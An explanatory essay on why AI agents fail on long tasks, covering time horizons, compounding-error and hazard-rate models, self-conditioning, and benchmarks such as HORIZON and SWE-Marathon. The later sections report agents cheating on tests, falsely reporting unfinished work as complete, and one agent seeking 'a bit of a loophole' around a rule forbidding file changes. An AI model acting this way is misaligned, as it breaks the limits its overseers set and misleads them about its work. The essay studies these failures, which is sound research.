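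An agent can limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of the stops that Anthropic analysed, and asked about a vague or incomplete request in another 13%. Asking can prevent failures, and the stock-keeping agent would have avoided its own if it had asked whether to leave the import module for another day. Asking also shortens the turn, so an agent that asks more may look less autonomous even while it handles harder work.

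These questions are some evidence that the agent responds to difficulty. Anthropic points out that they don't show it asks at the right moments. Counting questions also misses the times when the agent should have asked but carried on instead, which OpenAI's researchers still run into. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

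### Did OpenAI's agents stop improving on real work?

OpenAI's reports are the closest thing to a test of the whole argument, because they group real tasks by how long a person would take and estimate how often the agent succeeded. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours.

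Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded unaided only 86% of the time. He estimated that the 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and said that July alone looked similar. In METR's tests, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours. Naam conceded that the two sets of tasks were not alike, but thought the gap between the horizons was too large for that to explain.

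If the horizon on real work stayed at 15 minutes while the models improved, the reason may be that researchers gave the agents harder tasks, that the agents did not become more reliable on this kind of work, or that the measurement hides an improvement.

The method of measurement explains at least part of this result. Naam compared July with an average that includes July, rather than with January. Use of agents at OpenAI grew quickly during those months, so if the average counts every session equally, recent sessions dominate it. July would then resemble the average even if January had been much worse. Also, when success on the shortest tasks is only 86%, a change of a few percentage points can greatly shift the estimated 80% horizon.

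Counting only unaided successes is also a problem because people interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. When Anthropic studied why its users interrupted Claude Code, 7% already had enough help to continue alone, another 7% wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% had changed their requirements. If OpenAI's researchers behave similarly, some of their interventions are poor evidence of what the agent could have done.

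The November figures strongly suggest that reliability on long tasks improved. If the typical task takes three hours in the 2–4 hour group and six hours in the 4–8 hour group, the March success rates of 23% and 13% both imply a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in the illustrative model. The October rates of 46% and 35% imply horizons of about 2.6 and 3.2 hours. That is roughly a threefold increase in seven months, close to what a four-month doubling time would produce, though from a far lower starting point than METR's measurements.

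In the same model, the 80% horizon would have grown just as fast. But Naam found that it grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two periods differ, but the agents may have improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which would leave persistent failures that have little to do with length. Missing background could cause such failures, since a more capable model would still lack it. Anthropic's employees described a "cold start problem", in which they have a lot of knowledge about their team's code that Claude lacks, and explaining it would take longer than doing the job.

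That leaves the possibility that the tasks became harder. Grouping them by human working time controls for length but not for other kinds of difficulty. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated less monitoring and more of this coding, the overall success rate could fall even if the agents got better at both.

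The available evidence hints at a shift in the other direction, toward work that agents do well. OpenAI's September report lists technical help and the monitoring of runs among the uses that grew notably between January and August, and the company's agents later did best at these kinds of work. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output. This change in the mix of work may have made the agents' improvement look larger than it was. Tasks could still have become harder within each category, as seems to have happened elsewhere, judging by the Claude Code prices, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show this. The company could find out by giving its October agents a sample of researchers' requests from March, and its March agents a sample from October.

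## How fast do small errors add up over a long task?

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, both in METR's tests and in OpenAI's records of its researchers' work. The simplest explanation is that a long task gives an agent more chances to slip. Suppose the agent writing the inventory program has to take *n* actions in a row and gets each one right with probability *p*, its *step accuracy*. Suppose too that a slip at one step makes slips at other steps neither more nor less likely, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for the whole task

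success = *p*ⁿ.

To find the length of task that the agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. That gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps and a 90% chance of completing 100. Raising its accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

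This happens because the 50% length depends on the error rate. When errors are rare, −ln *p* is almost exactly 1 − *p*, so the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the chance of an error. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of ten errors.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. An agent with 50% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a one-step task. To have the same chance on tasks of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, it needs accuracies of about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, falling from 21 points to about one, so someone who tested only single steps would think that improvement was running out.

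Under the formula, a user who needs near-certainty can rely on the agent only for much shorter tasks. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run drops below 99% after about 10 steps.

### Are long answers doomed?

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made this calculation famous as an argument against language models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun lets *e* be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that models of this kind "are doomed" and that nobody could fix the problem "without a major redesign". He repeated this conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive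 LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If one token in a hundred were a fatal error, half of all answers would have gone wrong by about the 70th token, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet its conditions, which are a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to recover from an error. LeCun acknowledges at least part of this in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, where he calls independence "a very strong assumption".

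The least realistic condition for agents is that they can never recover from an error. A programming agent that makes a typing mistake usually sees an error message and fixes the mistake. Miranda proposes a model in which a system can go off track and come back. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, when it is off track, a 10% chance of getting back at each later step. Even on a very long task, it will be on track about 91% of the time, because its chance of getting back is ten times its chance of going off. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps would be about 1 in 23,000.

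How much an agent can recover depends on the work. Compilers and tests expose many programming mistakes, and Miranda's example is a program that checks mathematical proofs. But an agent can't unsend an email to a supplier, and nothing will prompt it to fix a mistake that produces no error message.

The error rate is unlikely to be constant either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the coherence of a long text depends mostly on a small fraction of "key tokens", so an average error rate over all tokens is misleading. Suppose 100 of an answer's 2,000 tokens are key, and the model gets each of those wrong 1% of the time. If only errors in key tokens matter, the answer will be right 37% of the time. If an error in any token were fatal, at the same error rate, it would be right about twice in a billion attempts. Accuracy still falls exponentially, but with the number of key tokens,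 which may grow much more slowly than the length of the answer.

A question can also have more than one acceptable answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a text can drift away from what the model saw in training and still be coherent and true. LeCun's definition of *e* allows for this in principle, since it refers to a set of correct answers. But because unusual text can be correct, nobody can estimate *e* by counting unusual words.

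LeCun's conclusion is therefore too strong, but mistakes do add up if they matter and the agent doesn't repair them. In some settings they add up faster than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell during a run, partly because models tend to make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in their context, an effect called self-conditioning.

### Ord's half-life

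*p*ⁿ is hard to apply to real projects because nobody knows how to count the steps. Setting up the warehouse database could be one step or fifty. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring risk in minutes of human working time. He borrowed the *hazard rate* from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time.

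The success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in every half-life. If *h* is the 50% time horizon and *t* the length of the task,

success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't be relied on to work for two.

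The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for the agent to complete them more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, the 99% horizon a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon a seven-hundredth. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise in the data.

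Requiring another "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, divides the horizon by ten. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR then estimated, an agent would need about two years to reach 99.9% reliability on tasks it now completes with 99% reliability. With a four-month doubling time, it would need about 13 months.

Ord thought the good fit suggested that long tasks have many parts, that failing any part fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. But he had compared the curves by eye and called the evidence only suggestive. His model also fitted people badly. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then give them a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

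### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard rate change. Gus Hamilton was thinking of Peto's paradox, the observation that whales don't get far more cancer than smaller animals despite having far more cells that could turn cancerous. Large, long-lived animals have probably evolved better ways to correct errors, and he wondered whether AI agents might also become more robust over long tasks. He used the Weibull curve,

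*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*),

where *S*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*. The scale λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, so a better agent has a larger λ. The shape *k* determines how the hazard changes. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute.

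The quantity (*t*/λ)^*k* is the total risk built up by time *t*. When *k* is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the total risk. When *k* is 0.6, doubling the length multiplies the risk by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, so the second half of the task adds about half as much risk as the first. When *k* is 0.37, the second half adds less than a third as much.

Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for people and every model he tested. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but *k* was not clearly related to model size. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, whereas models keep a higher background rate of failure.

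Within two weeks, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he explains that he was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He put the typical *k* for agents at about 0.6 and noted that it had barely changed as models improved. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon. A lower *k*, closer to the human value, would have explained this, but the model's estimated *k* was like that of other agents.

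The curves have very different consequences for a user. Writing λ in terms of the 50% horizon, *h*, turns the Weibull formula into 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*). The table applies this formula to an agent with a 12-hour horizon, except in the last row, which uses 1/(1 + *t*/*h*). That is a log-logistic curve, the kind METR fits, with the slope from the earlier illustrative model.

| Curve | Success on 3-hour tasks | Success on 24-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
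|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | 84% | 25% | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 74% | 35% | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 | 66% | 41% | 34 minutes | Half a second |
| Log-logistic | 80% | 33% | 3 hours | 7 minutes |

A lower *k* makes an agent more likely to succeed at twice its 50% horizon but less likely to succeed at a quarter of it. A research group that can throw away failed attempts may prefer a lower *k*, because it wants the occasional success on a very long task. A firm that lets its agent place orders with suppliers needs a high success rate on short tasks, so a higher *k* suits it better.

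### How reliable is an agent at 99%?

Suppose the inventory firm delegates only work that succeeds 99% of the time. It can give an agent with a 12-hour horizon ten-minute jobs if the hazard is constant, but almost nothing if *k* is 0.6. The half-second figure for *k* = 0.37 is too short for any real task, which is a reason not to take these curves literally so far from the data that produced them.

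METR's data can't show which curve is right. In the table, the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 and the log-logistic curve differ by only 6 points on 3-hour tasks and 2 points on 24-hour tasks, but their horizons at 99% reliability differ twelvefold. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for the other seven. A combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Using the fitted curves, Ord found that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. He slightly preferred the Weibull because it seemed more plausible in advance, but called horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

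To tell the two curves apart, researchers would need many easy tasks on which agents almost always succeed. More data near the middle would not help much, because both curves already fit there. At a true success rate of 99%, a hundred tasks produce one failure on average, and a single broken test could double that count. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR has 228. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 METR tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay in 2025.

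Even the 50% horizon is imprecise. METR (2026) said in a January note that its error bars have usually spanned a factor of about two in each direction. The 80% horizon depends more on the statistical model. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that it changed by about a factor of ten when the analysis allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A user who needs 99% reliability would do better to test the agent on a large sample of their own short jobs than to infer its reliability from a published time horizon.

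### Does an agent get safer as it works?

METR's data consist of the results of different tasks, some short and some long, so they don't show when in a run an agent went wrong. Hamilton took the low values of *k* to mean that models "get better over time" during a task, which would mean a long-running agent deserves more trust in its eighth hour than in its first. But a success rate that falls slowly as tasks get longer can have another cause.

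Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length. An agent's hazard stays constant as it works on either kind, with a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard tasks. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 92% of the time on the easy kind and 50% on the hard kind, or 71% overall. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds 50% of the time on the easy kind and almost never on the hard kind, or 25% overall. Someone who assumed that all the tasks were alike would use the 71% to predict a success rate of only 6% at eight hours. On seeing 25%, they would wrongly conclude that the hazard had fallen, when nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

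Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly produce any Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less and any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that had persuaded Ord. The hazard within each task could even be rising, as long as the tasks differed enough.

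Whether an agent succeeds evidently depends on much more about the task than its length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if every run were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve, an agent's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data, they all have the same result 83% of the time.

Human minutes are also an uneven measure of difficulty, as Hamilton acknowledges. If an agent had a constant risk of failure per minute and succeeded on 90% of 2-minute tasks, it should succeed on only about 21% of 30-minute tasks, since it would have to get through fifteen 2-minute stretches without failing. But as mentioned earlier, tasks of the two lengths are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so risk doesn't build up minute by minute, at least in that range.

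OpenAI's October figures have the same ambiguity. If we again take three and six hours as the typical task lengths, a constant hourly risk of failure that gives 46% success in the shorter group would give 21% in the longer one, well below the actual 35%. The agents may become less likely to fail as they go on, or the longer group may contain more of the kinds of work they do well.

### What repeated attempts can show

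Running an agent on the same task twice helps show whether its hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because either way it has to survive two hours. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average over a mixture of them. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than a fresh first hour, so two successes on the short task are less likely than one on the long task. If the hazard rises, they are more likely.

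Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and, in the main analyses, found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results for all five leading models in METR's older data suggested a rising hazard instead. For GPT-5, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a 74-minute task. Under a constant hazard, that longer task would be 120 minutes.

A rising hazard would fit the idea that mistakes lead to more mistakes, but this result is fragile. It depends on Zhao's assumption that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao also compared attempts from different batches, because attempts that start together may fail together from a shared technical fault. All five models in the older data still showed a rising hazard, but only three of the five leading models that he could test this way in METR's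 newer data did. When he used only the tasks in the newer data whose length METR had measured by timing people, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

Even if the result holds, the hazard may not rise during the work. Zhao points out that difficulty might grow faster than human time, so that a four-hour task is more than twice as hard as a two-hour one from the first minute. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving agents the same task at several lengths, for example by asking for only the first hour of a four-hour project. They could also record when each failure happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with a task of up to 20 steps, in which an agent fails when it first makes a claim. The study estimates the hazard separately for each step, so it doesn't have to assume that the hazard rises or falls.

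### What this gives the incompetence excuse

This uncertainty doesn't change the basic point of *p*ⁿ, that a system can be reliable at every step and still be likely to fail the whole task. Suppose the inventory program takes 400 actions that all have to be right, and the agent gets each one right 99.8% of the time without repairing its mistakes. It will complete the program only 45% of the time. If the agent has written a hundred import modules before, that shows it has the skill to write this one, but an agent with that skill would still be expected to go wrong somewhere in more than half of such projects.

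The likely cause of a failure can therefore depend heavily on the length of the task. If misalignment causes 2 failures in every 100 projects, as in the earlier examples, slips cause about 96% of the failures on the 400-step program. On a ten-step job, the same agent would slip in only about 2% of attempts, so a failure would be about as likely to come from misalignment as from a slip.

This comparison assumes that a long project offers no more opportunities for misaligned behaviour than a short one. That is plausible if the agent is only tempted to overstate its results in the final message, but less so if it could take a shortcut at every test it has to pass. If each step carried a 0.2% chance of an honest slip and a 0.01% chance of a deliberate shortcut, the slip would come first in about 95% of failures, whether the task had ten steps or 400. Longer tasks would then fail more often, but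 incompetence would be no more likely to be the cause.

The excuse is also weaker for some parts of a failure than for others. Over 400 steps, a slip is unsurprising, and it could easily have left the firm without its import module. But reporting that the program was finished was a single action. At 99.8% accuracy, the agent would get that wrong by chance in only one of every 500 projects, unless an earlier slip, such as losing its notes on the module, had already made a false report likely.

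## What goes wrong inside a long run?

The formula *p*ⁿ gives every step the same chance of going wrong. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way on a task so simple that a model could hardly fail for lack of skill. They gave the model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The list supplied all the knowledge the model needed and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

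They ran the test on two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake, so its accuracy over those turns can't have averaged more than about 95.5%.

The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They had trouble when they had to keep a total up to date while also looking things up. An agent writing the inventory program similarly has to keep track of which modules are finished while it writes the next one.

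### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake therefore didn't make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy still fell as the run went on. One possible reason was the growing length of the conversation, since models often do worse with long texts. The other was self-conditioning, the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes.

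To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier reply was correct, most models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length accounted for some of the decline. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. The conversation was equally long each time, so the mistakes must have caused the extra decline.

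Larger models did better on long runs. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the decline after mistakes comes from how language models learn. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, which is why it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. A long series of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

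The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that had been trained to reason before answering with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. It may also have helped that the software deleted their reasoning after each turn, so they approached the next one afresh. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their reasoning did not remove the effect, but that test was less reliable because the researchers had to fill the history with program-written reasoning.

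Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues sent many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are from 2025, and the developers of those last four models have since released stronger ones.

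If reasoning removes self-conditioning in general, the effect can't explain much of the rising hazard that Zhao found among leading models in METR's data, since most of those models reason before they act. But agents may also repeat mistakes in ways that a running sum doesn't capture. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on questions for a general assistant, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. In one case, a shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, since an agent might repeat itself only because it doesn't know what else to try.

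### Making a task longer under control

In the running-sum test, the model received its plan, but agents usually have to make their own. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how agents fail as the plan gets longer. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions that would complete it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions.

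The researchers lengthened tasks by adding steps that an agent could not skip or by joining several tasks together. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had solved every time, so when it failed a longer version, the difficulty of the original task was probably not the reason.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 36% of 3,132 runs. As tasks got longer, success usually declined gently at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after only a small increase in length on website tasks, and later on operating system and database tasks. Success fell most steeply on robot tasks. GPT-5-mini succeeded on 93% of the shortest ones, then on 41%, 26% and 7% as they got longer. Claude went from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%.

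If each part of a robot task independently succeeded 93% of the time, success would fall to 41% only after about twelve parts, and these tasks had only a few. The longer tasks must therefore have added difficulties that the short ones lacked. For instance, a robot that has to move several cubes must put down the first before it reaches for the second. In one failed run, the agent sent the gripper to pick up another cube while it was still holding one.

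Wang and colleagues sorted failures into seven categories. Applied to the inventory program, they might look like this:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A command fails, and the agent carries on as if it had worked |
| Instruction | The firm asks for all records except those of closed branches, and the agent imports everything |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every old record has a date |
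| Planning error | The agent deletes the old database before copying its contents |
| History error accumulation | An early table omits some records, and every later report reuses it |
| Memory limitation | The request for an import module drops out of the context window |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The request is still in the context window, but the agent no longer acts on it |

An AI judge then labelled the 1,995 failed runs. Planning errors were the largest category for both models, accounting for 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2% of Claude's, while a third of Claude's were environment failures. These figures may describe different models, because the caption to the breakdown names two older ones.

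The researchers conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but they break down the failures only by domain and model, so their figures don't show how much the mix of failures changes with length. The test design also inflates the share of planning errors. The robot agent had to write its whole plan before the robot moved, which left it few other ways to fail, and 95% of its failures count as planning errors.

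The labels are also an unreliable measure of how often mistakes build on one another. Only 0.1% of failures on operating-system tasks were labelled "history error accumulation", and none were elsewhere, which seems inconsistent with the 20–48% that Sinha and colleagues estimated for other tasks. The labelling may explain the difference. If an early planning error ruins everything after it, the judge can reasonably label the run a planning error without recording that later mistakes built on it.

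To check the labels, two people classified the same 40 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.61 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they would agree on 40% of the runs by chance, a kappa of 0.61 means they agreed on about 77%. The AI judge agreed more closely with one human annotator, with a kappa of 0.84, also on 40 runs. It may have matched that annotator's habits, so the higher score doesn't show that it is more accurate than a second person. Forty runs are also too few to test the rarer labels.

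### Software projects that take people weeks

HORIZON's tasks are short compared with those in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 software projects that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. The projects include writing a compiler for the programming language C and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. The researchers tested 13 pairings of a model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with an agent program, and gave each pairing five attempts at every project. No pairing succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. That is roughly what METR's measurements would suggest. Under the illustrative formula from earlier, an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds on 29% of 40-hour tasks and 4% of 400-hour tasks.

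The scoring is strict, however, so many of the failed attempts may contain a lot of useful work. One agent's compiler passed 778 of the 780 tests the agent could see, and the attempt counted as a failure. Another project requires a program to pass all 68,186 checks. A program with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each check would pass them all only about half the time.

Desai and colleagues looked more closely at 526 failures from ten of the projects. The agent submitted code that didn't work in 42% of them, ran out of time in 31%, and gave up or submitted too early in 8%. Some of the remaining failures involved attempts to cheat. In 524 of the 526, the agent's testing had some weakness. One agent ran 34,212 tests of its own, passed them all, and confidently submitted its work. Its tests had missed that the program accepted invalid inputs, which the official tests checked for.

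Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. With Claude Code, 42% of the attempts with the shortest streaks of identical calls succeeded, compared with 3% of those with the longest. This could be a form of self-conditioning, in which each repeated call makes the next more likely. But an agent may also repeat a call because it can no longer generate new approaches, in which case the repetition is a symptom of the failure.

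The evidence about memory is similarly ambiguous. When the context window fills up, some agent programs replace the earlier history with a summary. In one open-source program, Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored attempts that used a summary succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the rest. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The summaries may have left out details the agent needed later, but runs also tend to need summaries when the project is harder or the agent is making slow progress.

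### Can agents stop errors from building up?

Checking can greatly reduce the number of uncorrected errors. In the earlier example, the inventory program took 400 actions, and an agent that got each one right 99.8% of the time completed it in 45% of attempts. If the agent checks its work after every action and fixes nine out of ten errors, it will complete the program in 92% of attempts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them without an error. It gave each move to a separate agent and chose the move by voting among repeated answers. In the simplest version of the vote, the first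 answer to receive three votes wins.

To see why so few votes can be enough, suppose each vote is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong votes are for the same move. That move wins if it gets three votes before the right one does, which happens with probability

*e*³(1 + 3(1 − *e*) + 6(1 − *e*)²).

When *e* is small, this is about 10*e*³. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in 100 million, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is about 99%. Without voting, the same model would have an even chance of getting through 693 moves. Voting requires at least three answers for every move. If one vote in a hundred is wrong, three votes are not enough, because the system would make about ten mistakes over the puzzle.

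The calculation fails when wrong answers are not independent. If a model gets a particular move wrong more often than right, extra votes make the wrong move more likely to win. A few of MAKER's moves took many more votes than the rest, which the paper calls a possible cause for concern. MAKER discards answers that show signs of being unreliable, which is meant to reduce the problem.

Voting helped much less when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running sum with a mid-sized Gemma3 model. One reason may be that all the votes came from a model with the same long history in its context, including its past mistakes. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped more, which works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the current total and the next number. Telling models to recheck their earlier work was less successful. The checks filled up Gemma3's context window, and the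 Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

These methods suit work that someone can divide into small steps in advance, where each step needs only a little information from the one before and a wrong answer is easy to spot. For example, an agent can convert each of the firm's old stock records separately, and the firm can compare the totals with those in the old system. The methods don't suit designing the database, because two good designs may have too little in common for counting votes to make sense, and a bad design may cause no trouble until hours later. SWE-Marathon sought out projects that are hard to break into small, separate pieces, so most of them are more like designing the database.

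An agent can also go wrong when it divides up the work. HORIZON's database agent had one component to split requests into smaller questions and another to correct faulty queries, but it succeeded in only 37% of its 84 runs. In one run, the user asked for several statistics about a county's high schools, including enrolment and test scores. The agent wrote a single query, which counted only the high-poverty schools. That query may have answered its part of the request correctly, so checking it alone would not have revealed that the rest was missing.

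### Lost instructions and overridden ones

Suppose a firm tells its agent at the start of a run never to change the live inventory records, and six hours later the agent changes them. The agent may have lost track of the instruction, or it may have chosen to disregard it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can lose an instruction. The software may have cut or summarised the history, so that the instruction is no longer in the context window. Or the instruction may still be there but no longer affect what the agent does, which they call *catastrophic forgetting*. (Machine-learning researchers more often use this term for a network that loses old skills when it learns new ones.) In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user tells an agent not to modify sensitive system files, and the agent later writes a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its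 context. This is a competence failure if the agent really has lost track of the rule.

Desai and colleagues describe a case that looks different. They asked an agent to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and forbade it to change certain types of file. The agent restated the rule in its reasoning, then considered a way around it and called this "a bit of a loophole". It had just restated the rule, so it had almost certainly not forgotten it. Overriding an instruction like this is evidence of an alignment failure, even if the agent turned to the loophole because it couldn't do the work.

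The firm can start by checking what text the model received just before it changed the records. If the instruction was missing, the agent can't have overridden it at that moment, although it may have contributed to its loss by writing a poor summary. If the instruction was there and the agent's reasoning mentioned it, the agent probably overrode it. If the instruction was there but the reasoning didn't mention it, the case is hardest to judge, and the firm could rerun that step several times with the instruction repeated just before it. If the agent keeps disobeying, it probably hadn't just forgotten the instruction. If it obeys, that suggests it had forgotten, but the evidence is weaker because a reminder might also make the agent act as if someone were about to check.

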